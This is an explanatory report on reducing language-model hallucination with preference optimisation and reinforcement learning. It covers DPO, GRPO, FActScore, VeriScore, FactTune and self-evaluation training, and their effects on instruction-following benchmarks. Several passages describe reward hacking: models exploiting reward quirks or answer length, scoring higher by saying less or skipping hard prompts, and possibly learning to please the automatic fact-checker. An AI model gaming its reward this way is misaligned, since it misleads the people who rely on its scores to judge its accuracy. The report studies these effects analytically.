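# Training language models against hallucination with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and what it does to instruction following

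## Hallucination, preference training and instruction following: definitions and measures

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The text is nearly always fluent, but it is often untrue. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) refers to "convincing but factually inaccurate claims". Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination through further training that rewards true answers. This training could make a model worse at following instructions, for instance if it learns to answer everything in one safe sentence. Testing for this effect requires measuring both truthfulness and instruction following, and neither is straightforward to measure.

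Hallucination can mean either saying something false about the world or departing from a source text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company history that wrongly gives the founding year as 1987 instead of 1978. A summary that repeats 1987 is faithful to the text but false, while one that gives 1978 is true but departs from the text. Researchers who study summarisation mostly care about departures from the source, while those who train models for factuality mostly care about falsehood. In this report, hallucination means falsehood about the world unless otherwise stated.

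In practice, researchers check claims against a reference source rather than against the world itself. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures whether a source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia, supports a statement, and explicitly leaves global truth aside. Researchers therefore count some statements as hallucinations only because the source doesn't contain them.

### Pre-training and imitation

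Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus. This does not always favour truth, as Tian and colleagues explain using the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, yet its loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is extremely high whenever the corpus contains any other wording. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably have a much lower loss, because it gives at least a little probability to whatever the corpus contains.

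Developers usually follow pre-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. This teaches it to respond to a request instead of continuing the text. SFT cannot mark an answer as bad, because it trains the model to imitate every answer in the training set.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can penalise as well as encourage. The model writes an answer, something assigns the answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, which in slightly rearranged form is:

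$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer that the model samples, and *r* the reward. π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to *y*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

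The penalty is used because rewards are imperfect. For Rafailov and colleagues, its purpose is to keep the model to the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. Without the penalty, a model can exploit quirks in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Some developers still omit it. *AgentMath* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, does so to allow more exploration. That seems safer in mathematics, where a program can often check whether the final answer is right. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) stress that no comparably reliable check exists for a long factual answer.

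In the classic form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers and developers fit a separate reward model to the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The FLAME experiments found that ordinary preference training can add false claims. Factuality training uses the same method but replaces the human choice with an estimate of which answer is truer.

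### The DPO loss, with numbers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the known solution of the objective above:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. When β is 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. Because this kind of training reweights answers the reference model could already give, an answer that model would almost never give stays rare unless its reward is far above the rest.

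*Z*(*x*) is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt. If one solves the equation for the reward and takes the difference between two answers to the same prompt, *Z*(*x*) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and obtain a loss that involves only the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

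The pair consists of a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, and training averages the loss over all pairs.

In an example with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, so the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The modelled probability that the chosen answer is better is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each update is also weighted by the probability the model still assigns to the wrong ordering, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 in this example, so pairs that the model already orders correctly change it less and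 less.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, although at −1 and −6 the model has become less likely to write either answer. The formula also has no term for truth, so if the truer answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, the loss rewards shortness along with truth. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models exploit such shortcuts, including answer length and style, under both DPO and RLHF.

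### Offline and online training

Standard DPO is offline, meaning that the model trains on a fixed set of pairs collected once. The pairs usually come from the reference model, so they show the mistakes the model made before training, not the ones it makes partway through. In online reinforcement learning, the current model keeps writing new answers, which the developers score during training. Xiao and colleagues note that classic RLHF loads four models into memory at once, compared with two for DPO, and report that offline DPO tends to perform worse than online methods. One difficulty with online training for factuality is that the fact-checking must be fast enough to keep up.

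The online method that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. In the standard form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the advantage of answer *i* is:

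$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so their advantages are roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the reward would provide no training signal for that prompt. Chen and colleagues use a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. This may suit factuality, because the division inflates differences between answers with nearly equal rewards, and with an imperfect fact-checker those differences can easily be noise.

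### Counting supported claims

The discussion so far has assumed that a reward is available. For short questions with a known answer, comparing the model's answer with the known one is enough to assign it. But a biography contains dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. Min and colleagues found that 40% of individual ChatGPT sentences contained both supported and unsupported information.

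Their measure, FActScore, checks an answer claim by claim. One language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A retriever fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model judges whether they support it. The answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported. In an example from Min and colleagues, two biographies score 66.7% and 10%, where an all-or-nothing standard would give both zero. Human annotators who followed the same scheme gave the ChatGPT of early 2023 a score of 58.3%.

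At its best, the automatic version comes within two percentage points of the human score for a whole model. This agreement is weaker evidence that the method is reliable enough for training, because errors in both directions cancel in an average over many answers, while building a preference pair requires knowing which of two particular biographies is truer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is imperfect on individual judgements. They also found that ChatGPT, when used as the checker, errs mostly by accepting unsupported claims.

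Using precision as a training target can also reward a model for saying less. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty, and Chen and colleagues point out that the single fact is much easier to produce. Min and colleagues measured clearly lower precision in the later parts of biographies, probably because the early parts hold common facts such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to further ones. A model that stops sooner therefore scores higher without having learned anything. So does a model that declines the hard prompts, since FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

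Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, respond to this weakness and to another one, that FActScore was made for biographies and treats everything in an answer as a checkable fact. Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with whatever details of time and place are needed to pin it down. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a model judges it against up to ten search results. With *S* for the number of supported claims and *C* for the number of extracted ones, the score combines precision with a rough stand-in for completeness:

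$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs to get full marks for completeness. For each type of question, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, which was 26 for biographies. At that setting, an answer with one claim, which is supported, has perfect precision but an F₁ of about 0.07, while an answer with 40 claims, 26 of them supported, has a precision of 0.65 and an F₁ of 0.79. Song and colleagues note that the formula favours longer outputs, even when a short answer would be enough for the reader.

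*K* also depends on which models a paper compares, so VeriScore figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary measure, but it sets *K* to the median number of supported claims instead of extracted claims and uses GPT-5 as the judge.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, and usually they are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, 55% were supported, 42% were inconclusive and only 2.8% were contradicted. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people first met tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the two things together, so the claim counts as unsupported, whether or not it is true. Using this score as a reward encourages a model to make claims that are easy to look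 up. Those overlap heavily with true claims, but a model could raise its score by avoiding anything obscure or interpretive.

### Two meanings of instruction following

Xiao and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean the abilities a model loses when training improves it on another objective. Whether factuality training makes a model worse at following instructions depends a good deal on how one measures instruction following.

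One measure is the win rate, which AlpacaEval uses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval as a set of 805 instructions typical of what users type into a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model both respond to each instruction, and a judge model gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline at the time. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity.

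Dubois and colleagues then showed how much length alone can change the win rate. When they told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length, which narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise version is still about eight points below 50%, and some of that gap may be deserved, since its answers leave out detail that a reader might want.

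*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, a harder test built on the same principle. Li and colleagues filtered its 500 prompts from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Most of the prompts are well-defined technical problems. The judge works out its own solution, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale, once in each order. Li and colleagues, too, treat answer length as a possible source of bias in the judge.

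Neither judge checks claims against outside evidence, so a long answer with two invented details can beat a short correct one. If factuality training removes the invented details along with some true ones, the win rate may drop even though the model interpreted the request correctly.

The other approach is to ask only for things that a program can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear, output in JSON format, or no commas. Under the strict criterion, the late-2023 version of GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints and every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. A loose criterion accepts responses that fail only because of stray bold type or an introductory line such as "Sure, here it is:", but it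 can also pass a response that broke a word limit. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), later tests such as FollowBench and IFBench use more varied and complex combinations of constraints.

IFEval does not measure whether a response is true or detailed. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response is a single line naming John Gamgee, London and 1876. It passes, but so would a line with the wrong name and city, because the program only counts the words. A model that factuality training had made terse would easily meet this limit, but it might fail prompts that require more than 400 words. Its terseness would probably also lower its score on AlpacaEval, whatever the user had asked for.

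## FactTune: ranking a model's answers by Wikipedia or by its own confidence

In November 2023, Tian and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, described a way to train a model against hallucination without human labels. They score the model's answers for truth automatically, then use DPO to make the model prefer the higher-scoring ones. They named the resulting models FactTune. Chen and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for applying DPO to factuality, and many later methods keep the overall procedure and change one step. The results are dated because they concern the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, open models that Meta released in 2023 and that much stronger models have long since replaced.

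The group wanted to avoid human labels because of the cost. They cite Min and colleagues, whose fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies. At that rate, checking the 2,960 biographies in FactTune's training set would cost nearly $12,000, and a developer training on another topic would have to pay for new checks.

### From prompts to preference pairs

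Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, write prompts such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" and "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" A language model then samples several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ in content. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims. A scorer rates each claim from 0 to 1, and the average rating is the answer's truthfulness score.

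Every two answers to the same prompt then form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. Tied pairs drop out. With *m* prompts, *n* answers to each and *k* ties, the number of pairs is

$$m\binom{n}{2}-k$$

The biography training set covered 296 people, with one prompt per person and ten answers per prompt. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so there were up to 13,320 pairs. The medical training set covered 150 conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question, which gives up to 13,500 pairs.

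Before DPO, the model goes through SFT on all the sampled answers, including the false ones. This stage only teaches the model the format of its answers, a short informative paragraph.

The pairs record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A pair of biographies scoring 0.71 and 0.70 counts as much as a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.40. Since automatic checkers are unreliable on individual claims, the less accurate answer probably scored higher in many of the close pairs. The method depends on these mistakes averaging out over thousands of pairs.

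### FactTune-FS: checking claims against Wikipedia

The first scorer is FActScore, abbreviated FS. A Llama-1-7B model fine-tuned for fact-checking checks each claim against Wikipedia.

Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a sampled biography that describes Yo-Yo Ma as a renowned flutist born in Paris in 1951. Ma is a cellist, born in Paris in 1955. Two of the atomic claims are "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris". A correct check against Wikipedia would reject the first and accept the second, so an answer with only these two claims would score 0.5.

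Ranking answers against a reference text only works where a good one exists. Tian and colleagues restricted their data to people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, and they acknowledge that suitable sources for niche subjects may not exist or may be hard to retrieve.

### FactTune-MC: confidence by resampling

The second scorer, MC (model confidence), uses the model's own confidence instead of an outside source, on the assumption that the model is well calibrated. A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other confidence level. If the model is well calibrated, a claim with low confidence is a likely hallucination.

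To measure the model's confidence, FactTune first uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite each claim as a question. Tian and colleagues stress that the wording has to be precise. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might put half its probability on "cello" and half on "basketball", and the 50% would reflect the vague question rather than doubt that he plays the cello.

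The model then answers the question 20 times. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score. If 14 of the 20 answers to "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are 1955 and six are 1953, the score is 0.7. With *C* for the number of claims in an answer *y*, *S* for the number that Wikipedia supports, and *p*ⱼᵢ for the share of answers to question *j* that fall into group *i*, the two scores are:

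$$s_{\mathrm{FS}}(y)=\frac{S}{C},\qquad s_{\mathrm{MC}}(y)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\max_i\,p_{ji}$$

The idea of grouping answers by meaning comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If each wording counts separately, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probability is) is 0.94, the same as for a model that splits those probabilities between Paris, Rome and London. If the two Paris answers count as one, the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers when a small language model judges that each implies the other.

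Tian and colleagues mostly use a cruder rule that matches two answers if they contain the same words, ignoring stop words such as "the". To their surprise, this worked better than asking GPT-3.5 whether two answers were equivalent. In a biography test with 12 samples per question, the correct share was 0.840 with word matching and 0.794 with GPT-3.5. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, which harms a ranking less than GPT-3.5's errors in both directions. Researchers are still working on this step. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

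The MC score depends on the question and not on the claim. If one biography puts Ma's birth in 1951 and another in 1955, both claims become the same question, and both score 0.7. FactTune-FS would score them differently. FactTune-MC instead rewards a biography for raising subjects on which the model answers consistently, whether or not the biography gets them right. In the ICLR 2024 version of the paper, Tian and colleagues say they want answers that draw on questions the model is likely to get right. This can still reduce errors, since a model that keeps to such subjects will usually get them right.

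Ranking by average confidence also favours saying less. Suppose a biography makes two claims, one about Ma's instrument (0.95) and one about his birth year (0.7), for an average of about 0.83. A second biography adds the age at which his career began, but the largest group of matching answers to that question holds only five of the 20, so the claim scores 0.25. The average falls to about 0.63, and the first biography is preferred even if the extra claim is true. A false claim, meanwhile, gets a perfect score if the model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times.

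Tian and colleagues add a variant, FactTune-EC (expected confidence), which sums the squares of the group shares instead of taking the largest share. For the birth year, that is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the chance that an answer drawn at random is correct if the model's confidence is accurate. Like the standard version, it ignores what the original claim was, and it performed about as well.

The phrase "its own confidence" is strictly accurate only for Llama-1. In all the experiments, Llama-1-7B generated both the 20 answers and the sampled biographies and medical answers, so the Llama-2 models trained on an older model's text, ranked by that model's confidence.

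### Results on biographies and medical questions

The November 2023 paper tested the models on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The conference version used 125 people and 100 conditions. Its figures supersede the earlier ones, though later writers often repeat the earlier headline result. The figures below are for Llama-2 on biographies, and the counts are averages per answer. "Chat" is the assistant version of Llama-2, which Meta trained with RLHF.

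| Model | Correct claims, 2023 | Incorrect claims, 2023 | Correct share, 2023 | Correct claims, 2024 | Incorrect claims, 2024 | Correct share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 21.41 | 6.30 | 0.774 |
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 13.47 | 6.49 | 0.687 |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 0.895 | 19.32 | 2.76 | 0.880 |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.74 | 3.51 | 0.783 |

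Tian and colleagues reported a 58% cut in the error rate, from 0.252 for the chat model (1 − 0.748) to 0.105 for FactTune-FS (1 − 0.895). The same calculation gives a 39% cut for FactTune-MC. On medical questions, the correct share rose from 0.636 for the chat model to 0.783 for FactTune-FS, a 40% cut in the error rate.

The 2024 figures work out to a 47% cut in the error rate on biographies. The abstract of that version gives 53%, which is probably a mistake, because 53% is the share of the error rate that remained. The cut on medical questions grew to 50%.

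These percentages compare FactTune with the chat model, which was not its starting point. The chat model is a general assistant, while FactTune-FS began as a base model, went through SFT on short biographies, and was then tested on short biographies. Its error rate was 65% lower than that of its own SFT model in the first version and 62% lower in the second. Both sets of figures are correct, but the comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of the preference training.

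On Llama-2, FactTune-FS made more correct claims than the SFT model and fewer incorrect ones, so its higher share of correct claims did not come simply from saying less. On Llama-1 in the 2023 version, the total number of claims fell from about 26 to 19, but the whole drop was in incorrect claims, and the number of correct ones rose slightly. This is better than one might expect, because Tian and colleagues did not restrict length when they formed their preference pairs, and Chen and colleagues warn that DPO on such pairs can make answers much shorter.

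In the 2023 version, FactTune-MC lowered the average number of correct claims per biography from 13.78 to 10.59 on Llama-1 and from 12.19 to 11.31 on Llama-2, compared with 19.03 for the chat model. Part of the gain in precision therefore comes from leaving claims out, as the scoring rule would suggest. On the larger test set, FactTune-MC's precision was well above the SFT model's (0.783 against 0.687) but less than a percentage point above the chat model's, and it made little more than half as many correct claims as the chat model. A user who wanted an informative biography might well prefer the chat model's.

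The results differ on medical questions, where FactTune-MC increased Llama-1's correct claims from 10.75 to 12.31 in the 2023 version but also increased its incorrect claims from 6.31 to 6.88. The share of correct claims therefore barely changed, from 0.630 to 0.642. The gain is somewhat larger in the conference version, from 0.600 to 0.668.

Some of the baselines changed a lot between the two versions. The Llama-1 SFT model's correct share on biographies rose from 0.568 to 0.696 while FactTune-FS stayed at 0.812, so the apparent gain fell from about 24 points to 12. FactTune-FS does better than the SFT model in every comparison, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

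The paper's sample answers also show that errors remain after FactTune. Both FactTune models correctly give Aden as the birthplace of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani, while the SFT model gives Mumbai. But in the biographies of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, FactTune-FS includes a Best Actress Oscar nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she wrote and directed but did not act in, and FactTune-MC dates the film to 2012, five years too early.

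### Comparison with decoding methods

Other methods intervene during generation and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Tian and colleagues compared FactTune with two of them, both applied to the SFT model. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) favours tokens whose predicted probability rises from an earlier layer to the final one. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction. Tian and colleagues found that direction by contrasting correct and incorrect claims from the training answers, as labelled by FActScore.

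In the 2023 version, DoLa reached a correct share of 0.696 on Llama-2 biographies, about the same as the SFT model without it. ITI reached 0.760 and FactTune-FS reached 0.895. ITI is perhaps the fairer comparison, because it used the same kind of labels. On medical questions it scored 0.730, above FactTune-MC (0.704) but below FactTune-FS (0.783). In the conference version, ITI's score on medical questions fell to 0.690, slightly below FactTune-MC's 0.706. FactTune-FS beat both decoding methods in both versions.

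A developer can also use both approaches at once. Adding DoLa to FactTune-FS raised the share of correct claims in three of four cases, in both versions of the paper. The exception was Llama-2 on biographies, where the share fell from 0.895 to 0.865 in the first version. Answers can also lose detail. With Llama-1 biographies in the 2023 version, the share rose from 0.812 to 0.864, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 14.81 to 12.44. Tian and colleagues take the overall pattern as a sign that the two approaches work through different mechanisms, but say their test was not comprehensive.

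### Whether people agreed

Tian and colleagues use FActScore both to train FactTune-FS and to evaluate it, so the model could have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. This is less of a concern for FactTune-MC, because its training never used the Wikipedia check and it still scored higher than the SFT model on biographies.

Tian and colleagues tested for this kind of reward hacking by hiring people through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each person received a prompt, an answer and the title of the relevant Wikipedia article, and counted the facts and errors in the answer. The test covered Llama-1, with 25 answers per model.

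For biographies, the correct share according to human raters rose from 0.582 for the SFT model to 0.846 for FactTune-FS. FActScore, the automatic scorer, rated the same answers at 0.669 and 0.921. It overestimated the correct share by about nine points before FactTune-FS training and eight points after. The gain still looks real, because it was about 26 points by the human count and 25 by FActScore. But the human raters found an error rate of about 15% after training, roughly twice what FActScore reported.

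The medical answers are less reassuring because human raters measured a smaller gain than FActScore did. The human scores rose from 0.662 to 0.838, or about 18 points, while FActScore rose from 0.534 to 0.806, or about 27. Either FActScore rated the SFT model's medical answers too low, or FactTune-FS had partly learned to write answers that score well on FActScore. A sample of 25 answers per model is too small to tell which. The human raters also used Wikipedia, so any gaps or mistakes in it would affect their scores too.

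As a second check, GPT-4 counted the errors in each answer. Its average counts rose and fell with FActScore's across the six combinations of model and task compared.

Later comparisons with FactTune are scarce and hard to interpret. *Mask-DPO* (2025) reports a correct share of 56.83% for FactTune, 62.96% for FLAME and 77.53% for its own method, but these figures come from a competing method's own evaluation. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) leaves FactTune out of its comparison, citing private training data and the two million GPT-3.5 calls the method would need.

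### Relevance, tone and instruction following

Tian and colleagues checked medical answers for relevance as well as truth. GPT-3.5 judged whether each claim was relevant to the question, and only relevant claims counted as correct. For biographies, they saw that nearly every claim was about the right person, so they skipped the check to save money. However, the training signal did not include relevance, so a true but irrelevant claim would still have raised an answer's score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five later methods, not including FactTune, and found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answers at length.

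FactTune also changed the style of the answers, which Tian and colleagues describe as more direct and objective, with simpler sentences and less storytelling. Some biographies presented accurate facts out of chronological order. The FactTune-FS biography of Ambani, for instance, starts with his company and wealth, then gives his birth. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 cases with Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 cases with Llama-2.

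The conference version replaces this with a test of fluency on 100 samples. GPT-4 found FactTune-EC more fluent than the SFT model in 80% of cases and FactTune-MC in 75%, but FactTune-FS in only 33%. DoLa did worst, at 16%. GPT-4 therefore judged FactTune-FS, which gave the most accurate answers, less fluent than the SFT model it started from. This test is the closest the paper comes to a win rate, but it covers only fluency, on the kinds of prompt the models were trained for.

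The FactTune paper includes no test of general instruction following, such as AlpacaEval or IFEval. All its test prompts asked for a biography or for information about a medical condition, so the results would not show whether a FactTune model had lost the ability to write a poem or stay under 100 words. The FLAME experiments later measured the effect of similar training on instruction following.

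The paper's most relevant test applied factuality training to Llama-2-Chat, which could already follow a wide range of instructions. In the 2023 version, FactTune-FS raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 0.748 to 0.831, and FactTune-MC raised it to 0.812. The number of correct claims did not fall, and FactTune-FS cut incorrect ones from 6.41 to 4.06. The conference version reports smaller gains. FactTune-FS raised the share from 0.774 to 0.821, but correct claims fell from 21.41 to 20.02. FactTune-MC reached 0.795, and DoLa, applied to the same chat model without training, reached 0.793.

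According to the conference figures, FactTune-FS cut the chat model's error rate by about 21% on biographies and about 13% on medical questions. These cuts are far smaller than the headline figures, and they are a better guide to what a chatbot developer could have expected. The training data may partly explain why they were smaller. The description of the datasets implies that the chat model trained on the same Llama-1 answers as the other models. If so, it was learning to rank texts quite unlike those it would write itself.

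Tian and colleagues also trained the chat model on one task and tested it on the other. Training on medical questions raised the correct share on biographies from 0.774 to 0.796, and training on biographies raised the correct share on medical questions from 0.619 to 0.635. The gains are small, but they suggest that the model learned something more general than which facts to mention about famous people.

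Tian and colleagues conclude that factuality training and RLHF can work together, but they leave open how best to combine the two kinds of reward. They tested only running one after the other, which leaves nothing except the pull towards the reference model to protect the first stage's training during the second. Mixing both kinds of preference in one stage would raise a different problem, because the rankings will sometimes disagree. For example, a human rater may prefer a warm, detailed answer with one mistake to a curt answer with none, while a factuality scorer will prefer the curt one.

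## Models trained on their own judgement of what is true

FactTune-MC measures a model's confidence by resampling, which gives a false birth year the same score as the true one. A more direct method is to show the model its own claim and ask whether it is true. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the model's answer as a training signal. They aimed to reduce errors where the model has the relevant knowledge. A model may give the wrong date in one sample and the right one in the next, and they expected it to be better at recognising the right date than at producing it every time.

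### From a True/False question to preference pairs

The prompt contains a few worked examples, a question, a proposed answer and two options, A for true and B for false. Zhang and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives to "A", which they call p(True). For a biography, GPT-3.5 first splits the text into atomic claims and writes a question for each, as in FactTune. The model then judges each claim alongside its question, and the average p(True) is the biography's score. Because the prompt includes the specific detail being judged, such as a birth year, the model can give a false year a lower score than the true one.

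In early trials the models were overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage called self-knowledge tuning (SK-Tuning) before the preference training. They took 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and had the model answer each one 30 times. A smaller language model compared every answer with the known correct one, which produced about 2.47 million labelled examples. The model then trained to give the right letter for its own answers. With *r*₊ for the right letter and *r*₋ for the wrong one, the loss for an answer *a* to a question *q* is:

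$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(r_+\mid q,a)-\log\pi(r_-\mid q,a)\big)=-\log\frac{\pi(r_+\mid q,a)}{\pi(r_+\mid q,a)+\pi(r_-\mid q,a)}$$

The right-hand side shows why this improves calibration. If the model puts 0.8 on "true" and 0.2 on "false", the loss is 0.22 when the answer is correct and 1.61 when it is wrong. If the model cannot tell a group of answers apart and 70% of them are correct, the average loss over the group is lowest when p(True) is 0.7, the model's actual chance of being right.

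For each training prompt, the original model writes 30 answers and the tuned copy scores them. With Llama-2-7B, the top half count as chosen and the bottom half as rejected. Every chosen answer forms a pair with every rejected one, for up to 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. With Llama-1-7B, only the top 30% count as chosen, for up to 9 × 21 = 189 pairs. FactTune would form up to 435 pairs from 30 answers, including pairs of two good answers or two bad ones. DPO then trains the original model on the pairs.

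Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing no external knowledge or human intervention. This description fits the preference stage better than the whole procedure, since the judge learned from more than 80,000 questions with known answers and GPT-3.5 prepared the claims. The method applies what the model learned from quiz questions to texts that have no answer key.

### Results on misconceptions and biographies

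Zhang and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training. One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, with 41 questions for training and 735 for testing. The other was writing biographies, with 50 people for training and 100 for testing. The table gives the results for Llama-2. "Untuned" and "tuned" refer to whether the judge went through SK-Tuning, and the claim counts are averages per biography.

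| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: informative | TruthfulQA: both | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.4% | 88.2% | 39.0% | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune-MC | – | – | – | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation, untuned | 44.5% | 94.9% | 41.1% | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Self-evaluation, tuned | 55.1% | 98.1% | 53.4% | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

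The tuned judge gave the best result on every percentage in the table. In the biographies, however, the number of incorrect claims rose from 12.65 to 14.44. The FActScore still improved because the number of correct claims rose faster. On Llama-1, correct claims rose from 7.70 to 8.54 and incorrect ones fell from 16.92 to 13.49.

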